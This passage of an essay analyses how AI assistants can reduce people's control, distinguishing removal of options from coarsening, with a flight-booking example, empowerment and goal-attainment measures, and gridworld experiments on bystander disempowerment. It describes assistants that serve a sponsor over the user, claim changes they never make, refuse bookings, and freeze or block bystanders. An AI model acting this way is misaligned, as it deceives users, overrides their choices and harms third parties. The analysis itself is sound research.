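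- She, or something acting for her, has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- She has enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby.
- The goals of anyone or anything acting for her are sufficiently aligned with her own.

Removal mainly reduces variety. If the traveller's morning meeting moves to late afternoon and the assistant refuses to book anything after noon, none of her remaining options lets her leave after the meeting. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety. They give the example of a heating system set never to run at full power, which fails in weather it could have handled. An assistant instructed to refuse four flights resembles this heater because new instructions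 would restore the traveller's options, whereas no change to the assistant would restore flights that the airline had cancelled.

Having fewer options can also make it harder to change goals. In another of their examples, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport saves most of the holiday by booking a later flight. Without a later flight, the tourist can't change the smaller goal to protect the larger one. Chin and colleagues also observe that people's goals often grow with their means. It seems plausible that goals also shrink when means do, so a traveller who can never book evening flights may stop planning days that would need one.

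Coarsening mainly damages the control loop. The assistant that accepts only a time window fails at sensing, one that overrides the flight the traveller named fails at the decision, and one that agrees to a change but never sends the command fails at the intervention. The loop can also fail because the action comes too late. Chin and colleagues describe a doctor who rightly prescribes antibiotics that arrive only after the infection has spread. An assistant that books the right flight after the fare has doubled fails in much the same way.

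When an assistant favours a sponsor, though, every part of its loop may work, and the failure is in its alignment. Chin and colleagues compare this to a delivery driver who steals the truck and its load. The company has lost control of its delivery even though the driver is in control of the truck.

These matches are not exact. Chin and colleagues say that one loss of control can often be described in several ways. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. This was a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold, and also a misalignment, because pressure for frequent launches conflicted with the goal of launching safely. Likewise, an assistant that refuses four flights to protect a sponsor reduces the traveller's variety because its goals are not aligned with hers. So while removal and coarsening usually work through different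 mechanisms, this doesn't prove that they are different harms. All four requirements matter for the same reason, which is that they let people set goals and achieve them.

Stricter alignment typically reduces effective variety, because rules that keep a subordinate aligned also limit how it can respond. For example, a company could stop its assistant from guessing by letting it book only flights that the user has named exactly. That would prevent one kind of coarsening, but users could no longer ask for "any flight before noon".

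Control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues say that a shepherd with a dog can control a herd without controlling every sheep. A traveller who only wants to reach Lisbon by noon may not care which of two late-morning flights she takes if both arrive in time. The coarsening assistant takes away her control over the flight but not over whether she arrives by noon. This limits the claim that coarsening is harmful, because the same assistant can harm one user and not another. By the definition, an assistant that books the right flight nine times in ten gives less control than one that always does, but there is no general threshold for how reliable is enough. Chin and colleagues leave that to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

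### Losses to bystanders

An assistant can also take control away from someone it doesn't work for. Yang and colleagues studied this in simulations using empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states of the world and doesn't require knowing what the person wants. They add up a bystander's empowerment over a whole run with a trained assistant, then over a run with a reference assistant in the same setting. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander by the difference.

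A measure based on reachability would miss some of these losses, because it covers only whether an outcome can still occur. Suppose the buttons in a lift no longer work, and an assistant sends the lift up and down to suit its own user. Another passenger may still arrive at any floor, so every floor remains reachable, but the button she presses has no effect on where she ends up. Yang and colleagues describe the general pattern as different actions by the bystander leading to the same later state. This is coarsening without removal, and it is a good reason to think that a record of which outcomes are still possible leaves something out.

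They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Some of the assistant's actions are trade-offs, which increase the user's present and future empowerment and reduce the bystander's. Let δ be the least that such an action reduces the bystander's empowerment, η a measure of how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and ε the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If ηδ > ε, the bystander loses overall. For instance, if η is 5 and δ is 0.2 bits, the trade-offs reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 1 bit. If the gains elsewhere are at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits. The proof is simple, but it shows that the loss depends on how often an assistant takes opportunities to help its user by disempowering the bystander, not just on whether those opportunities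 exist.

The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each followed a planned path to a goal square, earned a point on arrival and then received a new goal. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to infer that goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account. The reference assistant acted at random.

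They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels, and tried both objectives on each layout. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
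| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only at the two higher levels of capability. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the layouts can't explain the difference. Greater capability did not always raise the rate. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, it fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

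The most capable assistants could also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. With this power, the rate for goal-inferring assistants rose from 58% to 96%, while the rate for the others was 27%, compared with 31% without it. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moved at random, so it already allowed for such movements and had less reason to stop them.

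The rates count every layout in which the bystander loses any empowerment at all, so they measure how often losses occurred but not how large they were. A rate of 27% also means that in the other 73% of layouts the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant. The procedure that generated the layouts looked for starting positions where boxes could hem the user in, to give the assistant something to do, so the rates don't measure how often assistants disempower bystanders in offices or hospitals.

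### How the bystanders lost control

Yang and colleagues examined runs from the layouts with the greatest disempowerment and found a different mechanism at each level of capability. Some of these mechanisms are closer to removal and others to coarsening.

An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run, and the bystander kept trying to reach the square but could not. This is removal, at least for that run. The assistant did this when it maximised the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal.

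The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user began to move that way. While it stood there, the bystander could not reach the squares beyond the gap. Over the whole run, the bystander could sometimes get through, but only at times that depended on the user's movements. This looks like removal over a short period and like coarsening over a longer one. The pattern did not appear consistently across repeated training runs.

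In the third case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Whether this is a loss depends on the reference condition. The trained assistant removes options compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. If the comparison is with no assistant, it removes nothing, since the box would have stayed where it was.

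Freezing is removal while it lasts, because a frozen bystander can't go anywhere. But the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. The bystander could still move at other times in the 50-step run, so its attempts to move became unreliable. Over the whole run, this is closer to coarsening, though it consists of many short removals.

Each of the four cases involves blocking someone for at least part of the time, so none is as pure an example of coarsening as the broken lift. The experiments therefore support the claim that helping one person can reduce another's control, but they are weaker evidence that coarsening does damage on its own. Yang and colleagues' method of estimating empowerment may also have made pure coarsening harder to detect. They tried each possible first move by the bystander, let everyone else act at random, and recorded where the bystander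 was after three steps. This captures the effect of where the assistant has left the boxes better than the effect of how the trained assistant would have responded to the bystander's next move.

### Counting the bystander's control

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a key had to be collected before a goal square gave a reward. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

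Across the 106 layouts, the joint objective significantly reduced the user's reward while it increased the bystander's. That trade might be fair in a shared office, but people may not want to pay for an assistant that gives a stranger's control as much weight as their own. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct way to set the weights. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic.

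It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. The grids were small, and the simulated bystanders followed fixed rules and never adapted to the assistant. A colleague who keeps losing meeting rooms to a manager's scheduling assistant might regain some control by booking earlier or complaining. She could also get an assistant of her own, but that could pass the loss on to someone else.

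## The view that both are one loss of power

Someone can accept that coarsening is harmful and still deny that it is a separate kind of harm. On this view, the traveller wants power over which flight she takes, and she loses some of it whether the assistant refuses four flights or coarsens her choice among all eight. One could defend this view by redescribing coarsening as the removal of a more specific option, or by measuring both losses on a single numerical scale.

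### Certainty as an option

The prevention-only reply to Pettit was that the draw takes away a more specific option, getting the 9:10 for certain. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, holds that a person is free to do something if and only if it is possible for them to do it, and this applies even to something as specific as getting the 9:10 for certain. The draw takes away the same option for each of the other seven flights, so the coarsening assistant has removed eight options after all.

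Carter says that he and Kramer have shown that the negative definition of freedom implies exactly the judgements about unfreedom that republicans such as Pettit use against it. If that is right, and it applies to coarsening too, we can explain what the traveller has lost without a second concept of control.

The removal and coarsening versions can tie on Steiner's ratio, but the tie depends on which options we list. Suppose we list sixteen options, which are asking for each of the eight flights and getting each of them for certain. The removal version leaves four requests and four certain flights, and the coarsening version leaves eight requests and no certain flights, so both score 8/16. If we add the eight options of having at least an even chance of each flight, the coarsening version scores 16/24 and the removal version 12/24.

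A more serious problem is that nothing is ever certain. Airlines cancel flights, so even the airline's own website never guaranteed the traveller the 9:10, and an assistant can't remove an option that she never had. A defender could lower the requirement to whatever the website achieves, say 99%. But then an assistant that succeeds 98% of the time removes all eight of these options, and so does one that succeeds 2% of the time. The prevention-only view had an implausible jump where a tiny chance fell to zero, and this argument has a similar jump near 100%.

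Listing options by degree avoids the jump. For each flight, we could count having at least a 10% chance of getting it as one option, at least a 20% chance as another, and so on up to 100%. The ideal assistant then offers 80 options. The removal and coarsening versions each offer 40, the first with ten for each of its four flights and the second with five for each of its eight. A small drop in reliability now removes only a few options, and larger drops remove more. However, someone still has to decide how much each option is worth, which is a question about how to measure power rather than what counts as an option. If the 100% option counts ten times as much as the 10% option, with the others in proportion, the totals become 440 for the ideal assistant, 220 after removal and 120 after coarsening.

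The redescription also makes losses harder to check. An inspector comparing menus would see no change, so they would have to make repeated bookings. Ten requests for the 9:10 would almost certainly expose an assistant that fails half the time, since the chance of all ten succeeding is 1 in 1,024. But the inspector would need about 3,000 bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure from an assistant that fails once in a thousand.

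The argument helps show when a random draw takes nothing away. Pettit points out that an offer a person can refuse adds an option and leaves her existing ones alone, whereas an offer she can't refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would, even if she welcomes it. So an assistant that sells a cheap ticket for "any late-morning flight" alongside exact bookings removes nothing. The traveller loses the option of booking an exact flight only if the draw is compulsory.

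### Both losses in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment, the measure Yang and colleagues used for bystanders' losses, in *Empowerment*. It can be calculated for any animal or machine that can sense and act. They saw two problems with just counting the available actions, much as players of the board game Othello learned to value positions that left them many moves. Different actions can lead to the same result, and the same action can lead to different results. Both happen when the assistant draws at random within a window.

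Their solution comes from the theory of communication. They treat a person's actions as a signal sent into the world and what the person later senses as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions can carry about what the person later senses. In symbols,

*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)]

where *A* is the action and *S* is the result. *H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before learning the action, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely results. The maximum ranges over every way of mixing the available actions, so empowerment describes what a person could do rather than what she usually does.

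With the ideal assistant, empowerment is highest when the traveller requests all eight flights equally often. The uncertainty about her flight is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and learning her request removes all of it, so her empowerment is 3 bits. With the removal version, only four flights can occur, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Learning her request again removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

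In the coarsening version, all eight flights can still occur, so the uncertainty is 3 bits as before. Once her request is known, two flights are still equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. No other mix of requests does better, because she can choose only which of the four windows she flies in. Removal lowers the first term in the formula and coarsening raises the second, but each reduces the traveller's empowerment by exactly one bit.

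Klyubin and colleagues also suggest that actions with the same effect may count as "just one logical action". The traveller's eight requests then count as four, as they did under Pettit's rule for telling options apart.

The scale has no jump where coarsening turns into removal. Suppose the assistant books the 10:40 with probability *p* for anyone who asks for a late-morning flight, and favours one flight in the same way in every other window. This is the coarsening version when *p* is one half, and a removal version that keeps one flight per window when *p* is one. Empowerment is 2 bits for every *p* from one half to one, because the request controls only the window.

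Reliability matters on this scale too. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Suppose a traveller can choose from eight flights, and her assistant books the right one nine times in ten and picks at random from all eight the tenth time. She is left with about 2.33 bits. By this measure she loses less than she would if the assistant refused to book half the flights, which would leave her with 2 bits.

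The word "perceptibly" also matters, because the result depends on what the person can sense and when. In the airline conversation described earlier, the agent agreed to changes but never made them. The user's requests had worked if judged by what the user read on the screen, but would have had no influence if judged at the airport.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Empowerment doesn't depend on what a person wants, so she can have a lot of it and still be unable to get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals and seven switches that don't affect any of them. Over three steps, an assistant can let a person either pursue the goals or flip switches. With the switches, she can flip one or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512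 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the switches, leaving her unable to reach any of the goals.

The measure also misses a fault at the first link of the goal-action-outcome chain. Suppose the assistant always swaps the two flights in a window, so a request for the 9:10 books the 10:40 and vice versa. Each request still leads to exactly one flight, so empowerment stays at 3 bits. But a traveller who doesn't know about the swap never gets the flight she wants.

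Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In their smallest case, an interface serves two goals and works 90% of the time. If someone rewires it so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the success rate falls to zero, but an observer could still learn the same 0.9 bits about the goal.

### Counting attainable goals

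Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does refer to goals. They ask, for each goal a person might have, how likely she would be to attain it if she pursued it. They then combine the answers as

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*ᵍ^ζ

where *C*ᵍ is the probability of attaining goal *g*, the sum runs over all the possible goals, and ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. The full measure also discounts goals that take longer to attain, but we can ignore this here because every booking takes the same time. We don't need to know which flight the traveller actually wants, only which flights she might want and how she would go about getting each one.

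If the possible goals are the eight flights, the ideal assistant gives a sum of 8, so her power is 3 bits. The removal version gives four probabilities of one and four of zero, so the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits, whatever ζ is. The coarsening version gives eight probabilities of one half. With ζ = 1, these also add to 4, or 2 bits. With ζ = 2, each becomes a quarter, so the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. In general, the coarsening version leaves her with 3 − ζ bits.

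| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books any of the eight flights as asked | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Refuses four flights | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Draws at random within the window | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Books correctly nine times in ten, otherwise at random | 2.33 bits | 2.87 bits | 2.74 bits |
| Swaps the flights in each window without telling her | 3 bits | −∞ | −∞ |

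With the swap, the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If the traveller worked out the pattern and asked for the opposite flight, her power would return to 3 bits. Goal-attainment power therefore covers both links in the chain and so includes losses from hidden or misdescribed options, whereas empowerment covers only what her actions do.

So the claim that both harms reduce a single quantity doesn't specify which quantity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. But they also compared the two measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 possible situations, five goals and eight actions. The rank correlation between empowerment and power with ζ = 1 averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Those environments contained no irrelevant switches or swapped requests, so the measures would probably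 agree less in environments that did.

### How much reliability should count

We can also understand ζ through the graded list of options. If we divide the chances into ever finer steps and count every step equally, the totals become proportional to Heitzig and Potham's sums with ζ = 1. If we weight each step by the chance it guarantees, they become proportional to the sums with ζ = 2. Setting ζ to zero would count every flight that the traveller has any chance of getting. The coarsening version would then keep the full 3 bits, as it does on the prevention-only view.

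Heitzig and Potham don't allow ζ to be zero, or even exactly one. They derive their formula from axioms, including that adding a goal the person can't reach must not change her power, and that her power over two unrelated choices must be the sum of her power over each. Someone who is certain to get whichever she chooses of four flights and two hotels has 2 + 1 = 3 bits of power, the base-2 logarithm of the eight combinations.

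The reliability axiom, which constrains ζ, requires power to increase when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a traveller would have a 40% chance of getting the 9:10 if she wanted it, and a 60% chance of getting the 10:40 if she wanted that. If these chances become 30% and 70%, her power must increase. With ζ = 1, her power stays the same, since both pairs add up to 1. With ζ = 2, it increases, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. To satisfy the axiom in every case, ζ must be greater than 1, so the tie between the two harms at ζ = 1 is only a limiting case.

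Heitzig and Potham explain the axiom by saying that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The axiom comes close to assuming the answer to our question. If the assistant keeps shifting probability from the 9:10 to the 10:40, and does the same in the other windows, the coarsening version eventually becomes a removal version with one certain flight per window. Under the axiom, every shift after an even split is a gain in power. So anyone who accepts the axiom has already agreed that this coarsening takes away more power than this removal.

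They suggest ζ = 2 partly for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0 bits. With ζ = 2, a person who gets any of the eight purely by chance has −3 bits, which they read as the mirror image of the first case, with nature holding all the power instead of the person. This makes the formula tidy, but it also implies that a traveller has more power if the assistant always puts her on the 7:00 than if it puts her on a random flight. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the 7:00 might disagree.

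A more practical reason to value reliability is that people build plans on earlier choices. A traveller who knows which flight she will be on can arrange a meeting, a lift and a hotel around it. But it is hard to see how this could settle the exact value of ζ, and how much the two harms differ depends on that value. With ζ = 3, the coarsening version scores 0 bits, the same as having no choice of flight at all.

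### The list of goals

So far the eight possible goals have been the eight flights. Suppose instead that travellers care only about the time window. There are then four goals, and the ideal assistant gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The coarsening version always gets the window right, so it also gives 2 bits, whatever the value of ζ, and these travellers lose nothing. They also lose nothing under removal if the assistant keeps one flight per window, but if it keeps only the four morning flights, they are left with two goals and 1 bit.

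Empowerment has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. They say that whether the results differ depends on whether we look only at the page or also at what the reader feels.

Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, makes the same point about every measure of freedom of choice, and credits it to Robert Sugden. Rommeswinkel measures freedom by how much information people's choices carry about what happens to them. This measure uses how often people actually make each choice, whereas empowerment uses the mix of choices that would maximize that information. One example is segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s. Black passengers had a legal right to refuse to give up their seats, but few refused, because the driver could have them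 arrested. A measure based only on their legal options would therefore overstate their freedom.

Accounting for how often travellers make each request can change how our two assistants compare. If half the travellers ask for the 9:10 and half for the 10:40, their requests carry 1 bit of information with the ideal assistant and none with the coarsening version. The requests still carry 1 bit with a removal version that keeps both late-morning flights.

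The list of goals can also make one assistant score higher than another by accident. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list may divide some goals much more finely than others. Suppose the list counts aisle and window seats as separate goals on the four later flights but not on the four morning ones, making twelve goals. A removal version that keeps only the morning flights still scores 2 bits. With ζ = 1, the coarsening version scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, if it always honours the choice of seat. The two versions no longer tie, even though both book flights as they did before.

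One of their remedies is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal. Then nobody has to write a separate list of goals, but whoever models the world still decides which states to tell apart.

### What one number hides

Suppose eight travellers use the assistant every week, each wanting a different flight. With the removal version, four always get their flight and the other four never do. With the coarsening version, each gets the right flight about half the time. Both versions average four successes a week, which is why they tie when ζ = 1. But after a year, four of the removal version's users have had 52 failures each and the other four have had none, while each of the coarsening version's users has had about 26.

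Heitzig and Potham's measure would not reveal this inequality, even though they designed their way of combining people's power to penalise inequality. Every traveller faces the same assistant and the same list of possible goals, so each has 2 bits under removal, including the four who never get their flight. To see the difference, we would have to consider which goals people actually have. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could weight the goals by how likely they are, but they deliberately leave this out of their basic measure.

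We can compare the two assistants without choosing a measure. A lottery over the eight flights gives each flight a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. With the ideal assistant, the traveller can bring about any such lottery by tossing coins to decide which flight to request. With the removal version, she can bring about only lotteries that give the four refused flights no chance, and with the coarsening version, only those that give both flights in a window the same chance. Each version therefore leaves her only some of the lotteries she could bring about with the ideal assistant.

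Neither set contains the other. The removal version lets her get any of its four remaining flights for certain, while the coarsening version never gives her more than a one in two chance of any flight. But the coarsening version can give her a one in two chance of a flight that the removal version refuses. This holds whichever four flights the removal version refuses. If it refuses one in each window, the two sets have no lottery in common, because every lottery available from the coarsening version gives the refused flights a total probability of one half.

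*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) ranks one situation at least as high as another if a person can bring about every future in the first that she can bring about in the second. Equivalently, she can do at least as well in the first situation whatever she values. The ranking doesn't order every pair of situations. For example, it doesn't rank being rich but housebound against being poor but mobile, because each lets a person do things that the other doesn't.

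A measure consistent with this ranking assigns each set of futures a number and never gives a larger set a lower number. Such measures can differ only on pairs that the ranking doesn't order, so none of them can count either removal or coarsening as a gain in power over the ideal assistant. (A measure that allows for human error can, because people sometimes choose badly from long menus.) But the ranking doesn't order removal and coarsening relative to each other, so different measures can order them differently, which is why the result changed with ζ.

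Comparisons within one kind of loss are often easier. An assistant that refuses the same four flights as another, plus a fifth, leaves the traveller with less power by any reasonable measure. Oberman proves something similar for advice. In his model, a person follows an assistant's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. He measures the person's power by what they can guarantee themselves however bad the advice is. If the assistant can recommend anything the person could have done, a higher ε never increases that guarantee, whatever the person values. His example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions but a year later follows them turn by turn and could no longer work out the route alone, even though every road is still open.

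To rank removal against coarsening, we need to know more about the traveller's goals. Suppose her favourite flight is worth 1 to her, the other flight in the same window is worth 0.6, and the rest are worth less. The coarsening version gives her 0.8 on average. A removal version with one flight per window gives her 1 if it kept her favourite and 0.6 if it didn't. If each of the eight flights is equally likely to be her favourite, the removal version also gives her 0.8 on average. She therefore has no reason to prefer either assistant before she knows where she is going.

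Her plans can break the tie either way. If she must reserve a hire car before she sees her ticket, she may prefer the removal version, because a refusal comes early enough for her to plan around it. If only the 9:10 would get her to a funeral on time and the removal version refuses to book it, a one in two chance of getting it is worth more to her than a guaranteed seat on any other flight.

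## The view that neither is a harm in itself

If the traveller's plans determine which assistant is worse for her, perhaps only her plans matter. The last of the four views is that an assistant does not harm her merely by refusing four flights or by giving her only rough control over which of eight she gets. It harms her only if her life goes worse as a result, because she misses the funeral, pays too much or spends the day worrying. On this view, a traveller who gets home when she wanted to has lost nothing, no matter how little say she had in the booking.

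### Giving up choice on purpose

People regularly give up options and control, often for good reasons. A diner who orders the tasting menu lets the chef choose the dishes, and a traveller who says "get me to Lisbon by noon" coarsens her own choice of flight. People also remove their own options. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The ropes remove an option he will soon want badly, and he is better off without it. A traveller might similarly tell her assistant in the morning to refuse any upgrade she asks for after midnight.

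Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) that an extra option can make people worse off, even though nobody has to take it. Choosing takes time and effort, and having a choice makes people responsible for the result. A man who misses his connection may blame himself if he could have taken an earlier flight, but not if there was only one.

*Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), a summary of a university class, reports a further argument against the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought it safe to want the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone, since people need not use the liberty they get. Dworkin replied that a person may object to everyone else having a liberty, even if they never use it themselves. Suppose an assistant starts letting its users hold seats on three flights and cancel two at the last minute. Each user gains an option, but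 everyone finds more flights full. The class also discussed how control over information about oneself can be bad for a person. For instance, if job applicants can release their medical records, employers may draw conclusions about those who refuse.

These examples show that giving up a choice can be worthwhile, but they don't show that the choice had no value. People gladly pay for a good meal, but the money is still a cost. Many of the examples also add an option, since someone who can either pick a flight or leave it to an assistant has more options than someone who has to pick. A person who thinks control matters in itself can therefore accept nearly all of the examples.

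Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat autonomy as self-government, which requires both competence and values that are really one's own. They argue that AI can reduce a person's autonomy in one area of life and leave it intact in others. For example, a programmer who works with an AI coding assistant for years may lose some of her ability to write code alone. They think this may not be a problem if she and the assistant together produce better code than she used to. In many cases, they say, depending on technology makes people less autonomous in one task but more autonomous in pursuing larger goals.

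They make an exception for losses of control over decisions and values, which they consider much more problematic than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic. Booking a flight could fall into either category. It is close to arithmetic for a sales manager who flies to the same office every Monday, but for someone deciding whether to visit an estranged father, it is part of a decision about the relationship. The argument also still treats control as worth having, so it supports trading one kind of control for another better than it supports the view that control has no value of its own.

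*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues for something closer to that view. It sets out five conditions that should all hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, then describes a case in which they can't all hold. It concludes that freedom of choice has no such value, though having more of it tends to help people get better outcomes. An opponent can respond by rejecting one of the conditions. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* instead assumes that living autonomously makes a person better off in at least one respect, whatever her attitude to it.

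Even if choice is valuable only as a means, we may not know in advance what we will need it for. Ian Carter compares it to money, which people want partly so that they can satisfy whatever desires they turn out to have. If the assistant drops all evening flights, a traveller who has never taken one may still lose something, because she might need one next year. Defenders of the view can count this loss as a harm because it worsens her prospects.

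### How long a menu should be

Mistakes are another reason to want fewer options. Heitzig and Potham use their measure of goal-attainment power to work out how many options an AI system should offer someone who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Suppose a menu has *k* options, each leading to a different outcome that she might want. They assume that she picks the one she wants with probability

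*p* = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses. If β is zero, she picks at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes. She can attain each of the *k* goals with probability *p*, so her power is

*I* = log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ *p*

where ζ sets how much reliability matters, as before. The first term rises as the menu grows, and the second falls. Power is greatest where the two effects cancel, which is where 1/*k* = ζ/(e^β + *k* − 1). Rearranging gives

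*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, e^β is about 20.1, so the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The answer depends heavily on β, which would be hard to estimate for a real person. With ζ still at 2, the best menu has about 6 options if β is 2 and about 54 if β is 4.

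The formula gives little reason for an assistant to refuse four of eight flights. Going from eight options to four reduces the power of the traveller in the table by about half a bit. Halving the list would increase her power only if she picked the wrong flight from all eight more than half the time. Helping her choose would be better. If clearer labels or a good filter raised β from 3 to 4, she would pick the right flight from all eight 89% of the time, and her power would rise by about half a bit.

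It is also odd that the best menu in the table gives her little more than an even chance of getting what she wants. This follows from setting ζ at 2, because the best menu gives a chance of roughly 1 − 1/ζ unless β is low. Her power peaks there because, under this measure, a wider range of goals makes up for some mistakes.

Someone who cares only about outcomes may not accept that a menu can be too long in this model. Suppose exactly one of 100 flights suits the traveller, and the assistant shows her a random selection. With β = 3, she has about a 6% chance of ending up with the right flight if she sees 8 flights, 10% if she sees 19 and 17% if she sees all 100. With a longer list, she is less likely to pick the right flight if it is there, but it is more likely to be there. Cutting the menu at random therefore never improves her chance of success here. A menu cut this way can score higher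 under the formula only because ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability.

The model leaves out the effort of choosing and any regret afterwards. Psychologists have studied these effects as choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 studies in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero. Larger menus made things worse in some studies and better in others, and they could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman proposed in *Choice overload* (2015) that four factors matter: how hard the decision is, for instance because of time pressure; how complex the menu is, including whether one option is clearly best; how unsure people are of their preferences; and whether they have to choose or are only browsing.

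This evidence doesn't support a general rule that fewer options are better. If overload depends on these factors, an assistant might reduce it by sorting flights or pointing out a clear favourite, while still being willing to book any of them. Most of the studies also looked at single purchases and measured how people felt soon afterwards, but a traveller who spends an hour finding a good airline may benefit for years.

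### Two experiments with narrowed choices

An assistant that can identify bad options can do much better than one that removes options blindly. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible in a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random, more easily to tiles with more trees.

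An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games rated every burning tile from zero to one. Apart from slight random variation, players could choose only tiles rated within a set margin of the best. With the widest margin they could choose any burning tile, and with the narrowest they could choose almost nothing but the top-rated one. Straitouri and colleagues tested many margins, with 400 games for each.

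The best margin was about a tenth of the scale. Performance was measured by how many tiles caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. Players with the best margin did 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The AI alone was far better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from the AI, but leaving people some choice added a little.

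Some of this success is built into the method. Since the margins run from almost no choice to a free one, the best of them should do at least as well on average as either the AI or the person alone. But finding the best margin requires a score for every game. In these games, every player wanted to save trees, and the researchers trained the AI to do the same. Travellers want different things, so an assistant would need to know what each one wanted to determine which margin was best for her.

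Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, measured how people felt about losing options as well as how they performed. They recruited 280 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. After each video, the participant had seven seconds to choose from six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

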